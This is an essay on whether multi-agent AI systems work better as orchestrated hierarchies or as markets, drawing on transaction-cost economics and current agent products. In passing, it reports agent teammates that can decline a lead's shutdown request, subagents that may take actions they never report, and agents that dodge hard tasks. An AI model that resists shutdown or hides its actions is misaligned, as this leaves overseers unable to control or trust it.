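# When AI agent systems should organize as hierarchies and when as markets

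## What counts as a hierarchy or a market of AI agents

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that share work or trade with one another. Whoever sets up the system can organize it as a hierarchy, in which a central agent assigns tasks to the others, as a manager does to staff, or as a market, in which agents with different owners take on tasks for a price, as outside suppliers do. Firms face the same choice when they decide whether to do something in-house or buy it. Economists explain much of that choice by transaction costs: the costs of finding a partner, agreeing on terms, checking the work and settling disputes.

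AI developers use organizational terms more loosely than economists do. They apply "team", "swarm" or "marketplace" to systems that work in quite different ways, so it helps to define "hierarchy" and "market" using one concrete job as an example.

### Agents, orchestrators and subagents

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) defines an AI agent as a system that observes an environment and acts on it, often towards a specified goal. Most current agents combine a large language model (a neural network that predicts text) with ordinary software that lets the model take actions such as searching the web, querying a database, editing a file or keeping notes. The model proposes a step, the software carries it out and returns the result to the model, and this repeats until the agent finishes or gives up. The paper reserves the term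 "agent" for systems that choose their own steps. A pipeline that passes text through a model five times in an order set by a programmer is a workflow, not an agent.

The operator of an agent system is the person or organization that runs it and pays for it. This is usually not the company that trained the model. If two rival banks run agents on Anthropic's model Claude, each paying Anthropic for the text its agents read and write, each bank is the operator of its own agents. From here on, owning an agent means running it and paying its costs.

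An orchestrator splits a task, assigns the parts to other agents, called subagents, and assembles the results. The usual reason for splitting a task is that a model can work from only a limited amount of text, called its context, which includes its instructions and everything the agent has read so far. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to the ideas behind its coding agent Codex, a session can become less reliable when logs and exploratory notes fill up the conversation that holds the requirements and decisions. A subagent can read four hundred pages in its own context and send a single page back to the orchestrator.

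### One job under an orchestrator

A firm wants a report on a company it may buy. The report has five parts: the company's financial filings, its lawsuits, its customers, its technology, and a write-up that combines the other four. Findings in one part can affect another. A patent suit bears on the technology, and the filings may show that a single customer brings in a large share of revenue.

The buying firm's orchestrator splits the job into parts and writes a brief for each. It assigns the four research parts to four subagents, each with its own tools and limits, and checks their results. If the filings subagent finds that one customer supplies 40% of revenue but the customers subagent barely mentions that customer, the orchestrator sends the customers subagent back with a new instruction. Once the findings are consistent, it assembles the report, either writing the last part itself or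 passing the material to a fifth subagent. The firm pays one bill for everything the agents read and wrote, including whatever turned out to be useless.

Commercial products already work much like this. According to OpenAI's setup guide *Subagents*, Codex starts the subagents, routes follow-up instructions to them, waits for all the results and returns one consolidated answer. The user can ask Codex to steer or stop a subagent mid-task. By default, Codex keeps at most six agent threads open at once and does not let subagents start their own subagents. OpenAI advises most users to keep the second limit because deeper delegation can multiply costs.

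### The same job in a market

The firm could also buy the parts from agents that other people own. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, sets out the steps of such a purchase in enough detail to follow the lawsuits part from start to finish. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, and Ethereum can also run small programs that hold money. Each purchase involves a client that wants the work, a provider that does it, and an evaluator that decides whether it is acceptable.

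- **Announce.** The firm's agent, as client, posts a job with a description, an expiry date and a named evaluator, and leaves the provider blank. With an optional add-on for bidding, it also sets a maximum budget and a deadline.
- **Bid.** Agents with other owners each sign an offer to do the lawsuits part at a stated price. The signed bids go to the client outside the ledger.
- **Award.** After the deadline the client picks a winner, and the program checks that this provider really signed for that amount. It does not check that the bid was the lowest. Crapis and colleagues leave that to the client's self-interest, since the client is the one paying.
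- **Deliver.** The client pays the agreed sum into escrow, where neither side can spend it. The provider does the research and submits it.
- **Pay.** The evaluator accepts the work, which releases the money to the provider less any platform fee, or rejects it, which sends the money back. If nobody decides before the expiry date, the client can have a refund.

The firm repeats this for the other parts. It still has to split the report and fit the pieces together, so the orchestrator's planning remains necessary even when the firm buys the parts. Buying them changes how the firm finds a worker for each part and what it is allowed to do once the worker has started.

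That second change is large. The orchestrator gave the customers subagent a new instruction as soon as something unexpected appeared in the filings. In ERC-8183, the client writes the description when it creates the job, and none of the core functions changes it later. A client that has paid into escrow also can't cancel the job alone unless it named itself as evaluator, which the standard allows. Crapis and colleagues chose this to protect a provider who has already done the work. To have the missing customer examined, the firm would have to reject the work or post another job. But if the lawsuits research takes three times the computing that the provider expected, the provider's owner pays for the extra computing and the firm pays only the bid.

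### Who owns the agents, and how tasks reach them

The two runs differed in two respects at once. In the orchestrated version one operator owned every agent and assigned tasks by instruction; in the market version the agents had separate owners and took tasks by price. People often treat these as a single difference, but they can vary separately. Reid and colleagues confine their guide to "governed" systems, in which one organization controls how every agent is set up, and set open markets aside. Even inside that boundary, they note, tasks may be fixed in advance, allotted by a supervising agent, or picked by the agents themselves. Crossing ownership with assignment gives four cases:

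| | Tasks go out by instruction | Tasks go out by price |
|---|---|---|
| **One operator owns all the agents** | Hierarchy: the firm's orchestrator briefs its own lawsuits subagent | Internal auction: the firm's own agents bid for the lawsuits part |
| **The agents have separate owners** | Directed outside agent: the firm rents a legal-research agent, and its orchestrator gives that agent daily tasks | Market: agents that other companies run bid for the lawsuits part, and the winner's owner bears its costs |

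In a hierarchy, one party has the right to assign tasks by instruction and to inspect, overrule or stop the worker, even if it never uses those rights. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a setup for its coding agent in which a lead session creates a list of tasks, and its "teammates" either receive tasks from the lead or claim the next free one. Claiming a task is not bidding, since no teammate names a price and the lead wrote the list. The setup is still a hierarchy, but a loosely run one. When a teammate sends the lead a plan for approval, the software approves it at once without the lead reviewing it. A teammate may also decline the lead's request to shut down, although the human user can stop it directly.

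An outside agent that a firm directs is like a temporary worker from an agency. *Atomicwork launches certified AI coworker marketplace for enterprise IT and security* (Dotson, 2026) describes one place where firms might find such agents. If a firm chooses a "coworker" from a catalogue and then tells it what to do each day, the firm has used a market only to hire the agent. The word "marketplace" in a product's name is therefore weak evidence of how tasks reach the agents.

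The internal auction is the easiest of the four to misclassify. It is not a market, because the bidders don't have separate owners with something to lose. Suppose the firm runs two agents that could each do the lawsuits part, and it lets them bid in computing credits. One bids 40 credits and the other bids 25. The lower bid wins, but the work uses 70. The firm pays for all 70, as it would have if it had simply assigned the task to that agent. If an outside agent had bid 25 at a fixed price, its owner would have lost 45. The firm can also cancel the auction or give the task to the losing bidder, because it owns both agents. The auction is still market-like in that bids may be a good way to find out which agent suits which task.

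In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider auctions as a way to divide resources fairly among agents. They also classify agent economies by whether they were designed or emerged spontaneously, and by how separate they are from the human economy. An internal auction that uses credits nobody can spend elsewhere would be designed and almost entirely separate. On the present course, Tomašev and colleagues instead expect a vast agent economy that emerges spontaneously and is open to the human one.

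Some real systems are hybrids that combine features of both forms. For example, a system might take bids only from approved suppliers and send all the suppliers' work through a central checker.

### Peer networks and the single agent

Some groups of agents don't fit anywhere in the table. The firm could have five agents with different specialities read everything, argue over whether the patent suit threatens the technology, and keep going until they agree on a text. Reid and colleagues call this a collaborative swarm, and a plainer name is a peer network. It has no central control, messages go in all directions, and the agents divide the work and combine the results among themselves. It is not a hierarchy, because no member has the right to overrule another, nor is it a market, because the members don't sell anything to each other and have no contract specifying who owes what.

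Agents can debate one another inside a hierarchy, as staff do in a meeting. Anthropic, for example, recommends its agent teams for research in which teammates challenge one another's findings and for debugging in which they test rival theories, but a lead session still creates the tasks and combines the findings. Debating agents form a peer network only if no one has the right to end the debate.

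The firm may also need only one agent, which could read the filings, then the lawsuits, then the rest, and write the report. There would be no briefs to draft, no bids to compare and nothing lost in handing work over. OpenAI says that subagents consume more tokens (the word fragments in which vendors measure and bill a model's work) than a comparable single-agent run. Anthropic says that agent teams use significantly more than a single session, and that a single session or ordinary subagents work better for sequential tasks, edits to the same file or work with many dependencies. That advice applies only partly to the company report, because its four research parts can largely proceed in parallel but the write-up depends on all of them. An argument that a hierarchy beats a market, or the reverse, is incomplete without a comparison between the better of the two and one agent working alone.

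### What exists at the end of 2026

Orchestrated systems are now ordinary products, especially for programming. In March 2026 the software developer Simon Willison (2026) described subagents as widely supported in coding agents and listed several vendors' versions. OpenAI enables subagents by default in Codex. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* describes several ways of dividing work in Claude Code, its coding agent, from a few subagents inside one session to scripts that run many subagents and cross-check their findings. Anthropic suggests these scripts for auditing a whole codebase, changing 500 files or doing research that needs verification. Claude Code's agent teams, in which workers message one another freely, are still experimental and off by default.

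The decision to delegate is also moving from the user to the model. In the spring of 2026, Codex started subagents only when a user explicitly asked. By September, OpenAI offered eligible accounts a setting called Ultra, which lets ChatGPT hand suitable work to subagents without being asked.

Markets in which agents hire other agents are newer and harder to assess. The cryptocurrency exchange OKX opened one, OKX AI, as a public beta on June 30, 2026. Developers list agents with their services and prices, and agents post work and pay when they receive results, according to The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026). Standard services cost a fee per call, and complex jobs go through escrow. OKX's *Features & Services* recommends escrow when two parties do not trust each other, and gives the example of an agent that outsources marketing material to another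 agent. Fifty service firms had taken part in the private trial, according to Ramesh's *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other* (2026). One early participant sells security checks on crypto wallets and tokens, according to The Paypers' *OKX launches marketplace for AI agents to transact*.

Each job on Virtuals Protocol, another crypto platform, goes through request, negotiation, transaction and evaluation. According to Google Cloud's *Virtuals Protocol*, one of the platform's evaluators is a Google model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, which compares what the provider delivered with the original request and the negotiated terms. Forkast's *The machine as buyer* leaves open whether this kind of trade is real commerce yet or an elaborate simulation.

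The best count so far is in *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026), which covers 386,665 agent identities registered across 26 blockchains, of which 20,922 publish services that other agents can call. On one network, Base, it records 11.64 million payments in 30 days through x402, a standard that lets software pay for a service over the web. These were mostly low-value payments for repeated, fine-grained services, with many sellers relative to buyers. Buying a data query at a posted price is a market transaction, but it is very different from inviting bids for the lawsuits part of a company report. The supporting technology is similarly uneven. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) finds open standards for connecting agents to tools, for paying them and for identifying them, but none yet for deciding which agent gets a scarce resource.

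## How economists explain making or buying

Economists call a firm's choice between in-house work and outside suppliers the make-or-buy decision. They have studied it mostly in manufacturing, where a firm might need a car body or an engine part. The theory began with the broader question of why firms exist at all if prices coordinate an economy as well as economists believe.

### Why firms exist

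Coase (1937) pointed out in *The Nature of the Firm* that prices do not direct labour and capital inside a firm, though economists of the time held that prices move both to wherever they are worth most. A worker who changes departments usually does so because a manager ordered it, not because relative prices changed.

Coase argued that firms exist because using prices is costly. A buyer has to find out the relevant prices, then negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. One long contract would save some of that bargaining, but the longer it runs, the less precisely the buyer can specify what it will want. Employment avoids this problem because the worker agrees, in return for pay, to obey the employer's directions within certain limits, and the employer decides the details later. Coase expected this to matter more for labour than for goods, because a buyer of goods can usually state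 the main points in advance.

Coase rejected two other explanations for why firms exist. The first was specialization, which he said does not require firms because prices can coordinate specialists. The second, from the economist Frank Knight, was uncertainty. Knight had argued that nobody would guarantee another person's income without the power to direct that person's work. Coase replied that contractors often work for a guaranteed sum without anyone directing them, and that people with unusually good judgement can sell advice.

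Coase thought that one enormous firm does not organize all production because, as a firm grows, managing an extra transaction becomes more expensive and managers make more mistakes about where to put people and equipment. A firm therefore expands until organizing one more transaction inside costs as much as buying on the market, or as much as another firm would spend on organizing it. A firm reaches this point at a smaller size when its transactions are far apart, unlike one another, or subject to frequent price changes.

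New technology can shift that limit in either direction. Coase suggested that the telephone would make firms larger, since it lets managers direct work at a distance. In a footnote he added that most inventions also change the cost of using prices. If the telephone reduced the cost of buying more than the cost of managing, firms would shrink. Economists now face the same ambiguity about whether AI agents will make firms larger or smaller.

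### What makes some transactions costly

Whatever a firm did, an economist using Coase's theory could say afterwards that it must have been the cheaper option. This weakness took decades to repair. In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, Williamson (1985) acknowledged that transaction costs had a reputation for tautology, and tried to identify in advance which transactions belong inside a firm.

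He began with two assumptions about people. The first is bounded rationality, which means that people try to act sensibly but cannot foresee or work out everything, so their contracts have gaps. The second is opportunism, which he defined as self-interest seeking with guile. It includes lying and stealing, but more often it means subtler things, such as disclosing only the convenient facts.

The theory needs both assumptions. People with unlimited foresight could write a contract that covered every possible event. Honest people could leave gaps in the contract and sign one general clause promising to share all relevant information and do whatever maximized their joint profit. Williamson remarked in passing that robots are obedient at no "social conditioning cost", though their range of responses is limited. How well either assumption fits AI agents is disputed.

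Williamson then named three features that distinguish one transaction from another. The most important is asset specificity, which is how much value an investment loses when its owner moves it to another partner or use. This differs from the accountant's distinction between fixed and variable costs. A truck is a fixed cost, but its owner can send it to another customer tomorrow. Training someone in one client's procedures may count as a variable cost, yet the money is gone if the client leaves. Williamson distinguished at least four kinds:

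- **Site specificity:** a plant stands next to the one customer it supplies.
- **Physical asset specificity:** a die stamps the roof of a single car model.
- **Human asset specificity:** an engineer knows one firm's systems in detail.
- **Dedicated assets:** a supplier adds general capacity that it could not fill without one large customer.

Uncertainty matters mostly in combination with specificity. A buyer who meets an unpleasant surprise can go elsewhere if nothing ties the two sides together, but if both have made specialized investments, they have to settle each surprise with each other. The third feature is frequency, which matters because special arrangements for settling disputes, such as a joint committee or a management hierarchy, cost money to set up and are easier to justify for large transactions that recur.

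Competition at the start of a relationship does not solve this problem. Suppose ten suppliers bid for a contract and one wins. During the work, the winner builds special tools, trains its staff and learns how the buyer likes things done. When the contract comes up for renewal, the nine losers can no longer compete on equal terms. Williamson called this change from many bidders to one buyer and one supplier "the fundamental transformation".

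### Hold-up and the ownership of assets

Once two firms depend on each other, one can demand better terms because the other has no good alternative. Economists call this hold-up. For example, a supplier might have to buy a special tool for 60 and spend 40 on labour and materials to do a job for an agreed price of 110. The job will wear the tool out, and before then no other customer would pay more than 10 for the tool.

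Once the supplier has bought the tool, the buyer finds a pretext to renegotiate and offers 60. The supplier should still accept, because doing the job brings in 60 and costs a further 40, which leaves 20, while selling the tool brings in only 10. Any price above 50 is better for the supplier than walking away, even though it needed 100 to break even. The supplier can also exploit the buyer, for instance by raising its price just before a product launch.

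The larger loss arises before anyone cheats. A supplier who expects the buyer to break its word may use general-purpose equipment, which can serve any customer but raises the cost of the job from 100 to 125. The buyer then pays more, even if it would have kept its word. *The holdup game* (2020) defines hold-up as underinvestment by someone who expects not to capture the full return.

Merging the two firms is one remedy, but there are cheaper ones. Coase recounted in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors* (2000) that in 1932, as a student touring American factories, he wrote to a friend that a supplier with specialized equipment risks having its customer force down the price. The businessmen he met were unimpressed and told him that the customer could buy the equipment, even if it stood in the supplier's plant. In the example above, the buyer would own the tool and the supplier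 would risk only its labour and materials.

Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore later developed property-rights theory, a formal theory of who should own what. In this theory, no contract can specify every use of an asset, and the owner is whoever has the right to decide the uses that the contract leaves open. Ownership therefore affects bargaining, because the owner keeps the asset if talks break down.

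Suppose a supplier can spend 30 to improve a process, which would raise the joint value of working with a particular buyer by 50. The two cannot write this improvement into a contract, so they bargain afterwards and split evenly any gain beyond what they could get separately. If the buyer owns the machine used in the process, the supplier can do nothing with the improvement alone. It would get half of 50, or 25, so it does not spend the 30. If the supplier owns the machine, it could use the improvement for another customer and earn 40. It would therefore get 40 plus half of the remaining 10, or 45, so it makes the investment.

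But the buyer may also have worthwhile investments to make, and only one side can own the machine outright. Ownership should go to the side whose investment matters more. Integration therefore involves a tradeoff, because when a buyer acquires its supplier, the buyer has more incentive to invest and the supplier has less.

Williamson agreed that common ownership weakens incentives, but thought Grossman and Hart had left out much of what goes wrong inside firms, including creative accounting and bureaucracy. He also pointed out that if the specialized asset is what a supplier's staff know, buying the supplier's machines gives the buyer very little, since the staff can bargain as hard as before.

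### Market, hybrid and hierarchy as cost curves

Many real arrangements, such as franchises and long-term supply contracts, are neither one-off purchases nor mergers. *Comparative Economic Organization* (Williamson, 1991) treats these hybrids as a third form alongside market and hierarchy, with its own way of coordinating, ability to adapt to disturbances and kind of contract law. Market traders can take a dispute to court, but two divisions of one firm generally cannot, because courts leave such disputes to management. This is part of the reason a head office can settle them quickly. A hybrid coordinates better than a market but has weaker incentives, and it has stronger incentives than a hierarchy but coordinates less well.

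The comparison can be drawn as three lines, each showing how the cost of governing a transaction rises with its asset specificity, *k*. The numbers below are illustrative, and only their order comes from the theory. The market line starts lowest and rises fastest, the hierarchy line starts highest and rises slowest, and the hybrid line is between them in both starting cost and slope.

| Specificity *k* | Market: 1 + 4*k* | Hybrid: 2 + 2*k* | Hierarchy: 4 + 0.5*k* | Cheapest |
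|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | Market |
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 4.25 | Market and hybrid tie |
| 1 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 4.50 | Hybrid |
| 1.33 | 6.33 | 4.67 | 4.67 | Hybrid and hierarchy tie |
| 2 | 9.00 | 6.00 | 5.00 | Hierarchy |

The first number in each formula is the cost of that form when the parties don't depend on each other. It is high for a hierarchy, because the firm pays for managers and loses from weaker incentives but gains nothing from closer coordination. The number multiplying *k* reflects how much harder it becomes to adapt as the parties grow more dependent on each other. It is largest for the market, where every adjustment requires a new negotiation between two owners who can each gain by holding out.

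The market is cheapest below *k* = 0.5, the hybrid is cheapest from 0.5 to about 1.33, and the hierarchy is cheapest beyond that. Without the hybrid, the switch from market to hierarchy would come at about 0.86. At that point the hybrid costs about 3.7, while the market and the hierarchy each cost about 4.4.

A hybrid is not always worth having. If its starting cost were 3 instead of 2, it would never be the cheapest of the three forms. At *k* = 1, the hybrid and the market would both cost 5, and the hierarchy would already cost less. A new technology could remove or create the hybrid's advantage by changing any of the six numbers. Coase made a similar point about the telephone.

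These lines also omit the cost of production. An outside supplier with many customers can often produce more cheaply than a firm that makes only what it needs. If that saved 1 in the example, the hierarchy would not beat the hybrid until *k* = 2. Williamson insisted that firms should minimize the sum of both kinds of cost, and a firm that merged with every difficult supplier would be ignoring production costs.

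### Why a firm cannot simply copy the market

The hierarchy's high starting cost needs an explanation, because one argument implies that it should be zero. If two independent firms merged and carried on as before, with the new head office stepping in only when that brought a net gain, the merged firm should do everything as well as the two did separately, and sometimes better. By the same reasoning, repeated mergers should eventually leave one firm running the whole economy.

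Williamson called this policy selective intervention, and he used it to reject several earlier theories of why firms stop growing, including one of his own. He had once argued that large firms suffer because information gets distorted as it passes through layers of management. But a head office that intervenes selectively can leave most decisions and information at lower levels. Economies of scale do not explain the limit either, since a buyer could acquire an efficient supplier and have it keep serving its other customers, although the buyer's rivals might hesitate to order from it.

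Williamson answered that the head office cannot fully keep its promise to leave things alone. He imagined a buyer acquiring a supplier from its owner-manager. The former owner stays on as manager and is to keep whatever the division earns after costs, as before, on condition of obeying the head office whenever it intervenes. Williamson found several ways in which market incentives would decay after the merger, even though this arrangement seems to preserve them.

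A manager who no longer owns the machines can raise this year's earnings by running them hard and putting off maintenance, and somebody else will pay to replace them. The head office can send inspectors, but an independent owner would have looked after the machines without being inspected.

The head office controls the accounts, so it can lower the internal price at which the division sells or charge it a larger share of overheads. An independent supplier could respond to a bad price by withdrawing its equipment, but the division's manager owns none. A guaranteed job is worth little to the manager if the head office can shrink the earnings that go with it. Even an honest head office would find it very costly to prove that it has not manipulated the figures.

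Innovation also suffers inside a firm. When an independent supplier has a profitable idea, it can ignore a customer who asks for a "fair share" of the gains. Inside a firm, the purchasing division will make the same request and probably succeed, since large differences in pay between colleagues cause resentment. If the idea fails, the supply division will ask others to share the loss. Williamson cited a newspaper report that Eastman Kodak had paid employees $3.6 million in a year for suggestions that it expected to save $16 million. He considered such awards trivial compared with what an entrepreneur can earn from a successful innovation.

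Firms therefore tend to rely on salaries and supervision. A salaried manager has little reason to damage the machines or fight over every change of plan, but also less reason to cut costs. This trade-off is worthwhile when the parties depend heavily on each other and have to keep adapting together. When specificity is low, there is no such gain to offset the weaker incentives, so the firm should buy.

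This explanation works best for suppliers managed by their owners. If the managers were already on salary before the merger, the merger weakens their incentives less. Williamson recognized that this leaves part of the puzzle unsolved, and he turned to the costs of bureaucracy for the rest of his answer. An internal auction among one operator's AI agents is a more extreme case, because no bidder keeps what it saves.

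### General Motors and Fisher Body

For decades the standard example of hold-up was General Motors' (GM) purchase of Fisher Body, a maker of car bodies, which Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian made famous in 1978. In 1919 GM had signed a ten-year contract that paid Fisher its costs plus 17.6%. In their account, later elaborated by Klein, demand for closed cars then soared and Fisher exploited the formula. Because it earned a margin on wages and transport, it hired workers instead of buying machines and put its plants far from GM's. GM ended the abuse in 1926 by buying the company.

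Coase went back to the records and concluded that none of this had happened. GM had owned 60% of Fisher Body since 1919, although a voting trust left the Fisher brothers in control for the first five years, and it bought the other 40% in 1926. The plants that Fisher built between 1922 and 1925 to supply GM's factories stood near those factories, in places such as Pontiac, St. Louis and Lansing. The two companies had disagreed about who should pay for the new plants, and GM paid for at least some. By 1924 three of the brothers sat on GM's board and its executive committee. Coase thought it absurd that GM would have kept promoting men who were cheating it.

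For comparison, Coase also cited A. O. Smith, a Milwaukee company he knew from his 1932 tour. It made car frames mainly for GM, using equipment largely specific to GM's cars, and the two companies worked together harmoniously for decades without merging.

Benjamin Klein (2000), in *Fisher–General Motors and the Nature of the Firm*, defended the hold-up story but placed the hold-up later, in 1925. He accepted that the contract had worked well from 1919 to 1924, and counted 12 of Fisher's 14 new assembly plants in those years as close to GM's factories. In 1925, GM's demand rose sharply and Fisher refused to build an important plant in Flint, Michigan. In his view, both sides had honoured the contract out of self-interest until it no longer served Fisher's interest, and Fisher then insisted on its literal terms.

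Coase also knew about Flint, from research by Robert Freeland, but read the episode differently. GM wanted to close Fisher's Detroit plant and build a new one in Flint. Fisher had other customers, and it could supply them more cheaply from Detroit. In Coase's view, the companies disagreed about the location because their interests differed, and the merger ended the disagreement.

Klein's revised version drops most of the alleged misconduct, leaving a dispute over one plant in which Fisher had a plausible business reason for its position. That is weak evidence of hold-up, though it fits a milder claim in Williamson's theory, that separate owners find it hard to adapt together when circumstances change. *The holdup game* notes that hold-up is well defined in theory but elusive in practice. The Flint dispute shows why, because a refusal to invest looks much the same whether the motive is extortion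 or ordinary prudence.

The theory does not depend on this case. In *Coase and the Myth of Fisher Body*, Peter Klein (2006) warned against rejecting sound transaction-cost theory because of a bad example. Better evidence for the theory has to come from studies of many transactions.

### Evidence from many firms

Monteverde and Teece (1982), in *Supplier Switching Costs and Vertical Integration in the Automobile Industry*, ran an early test of the theory on data from US carmakers, after refining it to account for industrial know-how. A supplier that helps develop a part learns things that are expensive to pass on to anyone else, so the carmaker becomes dependent on that supplier. The theory therefore predicts that carmakers should tend to make such parts themselves. The test used a probit model, a statistical method for cases with two possible outcomes, such as "make" or "buy". The results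 supported the prediction and indicated that the transaction costs that arise as people develop specialized skills help explain what firms make and what they buy.

Many similar studies followed. Shelanski and Klein (1995), in *Empirical Research in Transaction Cost Economics*, found the theory's main predictions increasingly accepted, across subjects from franchising to regulation. Lafontaine and Slade (2007), in *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries*, surveyed some 25 years of evidence on which transactions firms do best to bring inside and how integration affects prices, quantities, investment and profits. Besides Williamson's variables, they considered risk, workers' effort, firm size, monitoring costs and repeated dealings, as Peter Klein (2007) noted in *New Survey Paper on Vertical Integration*.

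Studies in this field typically find that firms are more likely to integrate when a proxy for contracting difficulty, such as the complexity of a part, is high. The evidence is strongest for asset specificity and less consistent for the rest of the theory. Far fewer studies measure transaction costs directly or test whether firms that followed the theory did better than those that did not.

A correlation of this kind may also have more than one explanation. *The impact of empirical tests of transaction cost economics* (Carter and Hodgson, 2006) critically examines the most prominent studies because many economists had taken them to support Williamson's theory over other accounts of the firm. In one such account, firms make whatever they already know how to make. The result from the car industry fits that account about as well as it fits Williamson's. A carmaker might develop a complex part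 itself because it fears that a supplier would exploit its dependence, or because its own engineers understand the rest of the car and would need months to explain it to outsiders. In the second case, it would make the part itself even if every supplier were honest.

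## The case for hierarchy

Most companies that build large agent systems have settled on an orchestrator, and at least one tried a looser arrangement first. Unlike Williamson, who worried about people who exploit gaps in a contract, these companies worry mainly about agents that lose track of a task or get in each other's way, so much of their case would hold even if every agent were honest.

### Why builders use orchestrators

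Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a research orchestrator that saves its plan in case its context overflows. After reading its subagents' findings, the orchestrator decides whether to finish, start more subagents or change strategy. With Claude Opus 4 as orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, the system scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal research test. When asked to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

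Much of that gain probably came from using more tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Anthropic found that token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. Its single agents used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. Subagents with separate owners would also have had their own contexts, so the result supports splitting up research more than assigning it by instruction.

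*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with multi-agent arrangements, giving each the same tools, prompts and computing budget. On financial analysis, the task closest to the company report, central coordination did 80.8% better than a single agent. On planning tasks where each step constrains the next, every multi-agent arrangement did 39% to 70% worse.

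According to *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, 2026), Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, first ran its agents as equals that claimed tasks in a shared file. Each agent had to lock the file while using it to avoid clashes, and twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three. Changing how they shared the file fixed the waiting, but the agents still made small, safe changes and avoided the hard problems. Cursor then switched to a hierarchy in which planners created tasks, workers carried them out and a judge decided whether to continue. This solved most of the coordination problems. The result is good evidence against peer networks but weaker evidence against markets, where an agent's owner could have earned more by taking a hard task.

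### Changing the plan without renegotiating

Suppose the lawsuits subagent finds, halfway through the company report, that a competitor has sued over the patent behind the company's main product and wants a court to halt sales. The other four parts now have to change. The filings subagent should look for money set aside for damages, the customers subagent for contracts that let buyers leave, and the technology subagent for a way around the patent. The write-up should probably open with the lawsuit.

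The first argument for hierarchy is that it makes plans easier to change. In open-ended work, early findings change what work remains to be done. An orchestrator can change a subagent's task with a message, while a buyer needs the seller's agreement or has to pay for a new job. Hierarchy's advantage therefore grows as plans change more often.

Anthropic gives the same reason for using agents in research, which is that nobody can plan the path of an investigation in advance. The other premise is Coase's point about employment. In the example, the orchestrator sends three messages and revises its outline. A firm that had bought all the parts would have to renegotiate four contracts with sellers who may know that it can't finish without them.

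Owning the agents makes quick changes possible but does not guarantee them. *Towards self-driving codebases* (Lin, 2026) describes a version of Cursor's system that did all its planning at the start. Some agents went in unhelpful directions and could not correct course until the next round. In the final version, each worker reports any concerns and departures from the plan when it returns its work, and the planner can respond with new tasks.

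### Context that is costly to put into a contract

How much the patent suit matters depends on why the firm wants the company. If it mainly wants the engineers, it may tolerate losing one product. The buyer could explain this in a contract for the technology part, but would have to guess in advance which facts will matter, and might have to reveal a confidential bid to strangers. The orchestrator already has this background and can pass on each fact when it becomes relevant. So a hierarchy should do the work more efficiently when good work on one part depends on knowledge of the whole that is hard to write down beforehand.

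The orchestrator also needs room in its context for that knowledge, and subagents help by keeping detail out. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026), Cursor credits this more than parallel work for its system's ability to grow, and in *The Orchestrator's Tax*, Garg (2026) considers it a subagent's real value. An outside supplier would keep the detail out too, but a hierarchy lets background information move freely between the orchestrator and its subagents.

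Context doesn't pass to subagents automatically, so the orchestrator has to write briefs. Anthropic reports that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries (quoted in Willison, 2025). A good contract would contain much of the same information. LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, summarizes a case against multi-agent systems from Cognition, another AI company. Cognition's examples show how hard it is to give every subagent the context it needs. The advantage of a brief is that a bad one is easy to correct, so an orchestrator that never revises its briefs has little advantage over a buyer who writes careful specifications.

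### Checking work before passing it on

Now suppose the lawsuit is against another company with a similar name. If the lawsuits subagent told the other subagents directly, they would revise their work around a mistake. An orchestrator can have a second agent look up the case in the court records before passing it on.

This argument applies when mistakes in one part affect the others, and when the orchestrator sees each result, and can see how the subagent reached it, before anyone else relies on it. The orchestrator can then catch mistakes while they are still easy to fix. Kim and colleagues found that errors spread less under central coordination than among agents that did not check one another's work.

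A buyer can check finished work too, but often can't see how the seller produced it. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) discusses A2A, an open standard that lets agents delegate work to one another. Under A2A, agents advertise what they can do but need not reveal their plans, tools or prompts. This protects their owners' methods, but the paper notes that it also makes the work harder to debug and verify, and liability harder to assign.

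It matters to see how an agent reached its answer, because wrong answers can look right. *OrchestraBench* (2026), which tests how orchestrated systems fail, starts from the problem that when a task goes to the wrong agent, the answer still looks plausible. Cursor tried giving reviewers a worker's full transcript, only its output, or only the resulting code. No single view was enough to catch everything, but combining different kinds of review worked well and cost much less than the work being reviewed.

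### One place to inspect and stop the system

People cannot follow hundreds of agents one by one. In a hierarchy, assignments and results pass through the orchestrator, and one operator controls how every agent is set up. A person should therefore be able to supervise the whole system mainly through the orchestrator.

*InconLens* (2026), which presents a visual tool for diagnosing agent systems, treats the orchestrator's messages as a compact record of progress and changes of strategy. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) favours central orchestration for work under human supervision because a person can see the plan as a chart of subtasks and their dependencies. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (2026) also values clear points where someone can intervene, and warns that looser coordination may be less reliable where safety is critical.

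In the company report example, the firm's lawyer might see that the orchestrator is about to have the customers subagent email customers about the lawsuit, which would reveal the planned purchase. The lawyer can stop the message, and the firm can remove email access from all its agents. If the firm had hired outside agents, it would have to contact each owner and rely on whatever the contracts allowed.

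A subagent may do something it never reports, however, so the orchestrator's messages are not a complete record. In *From Prompt–Response to Goal-Directed Systems*, Alenezi (2026) therefore calls for a detailed trace of every step, including prompts, tool calls, responses and errors. Controlling each agent is not enough either. Reid and colleagues warn that safe agents are not necessarily safe as a group, even when one organization configures them all.

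### The orchestrator as a bottleneck

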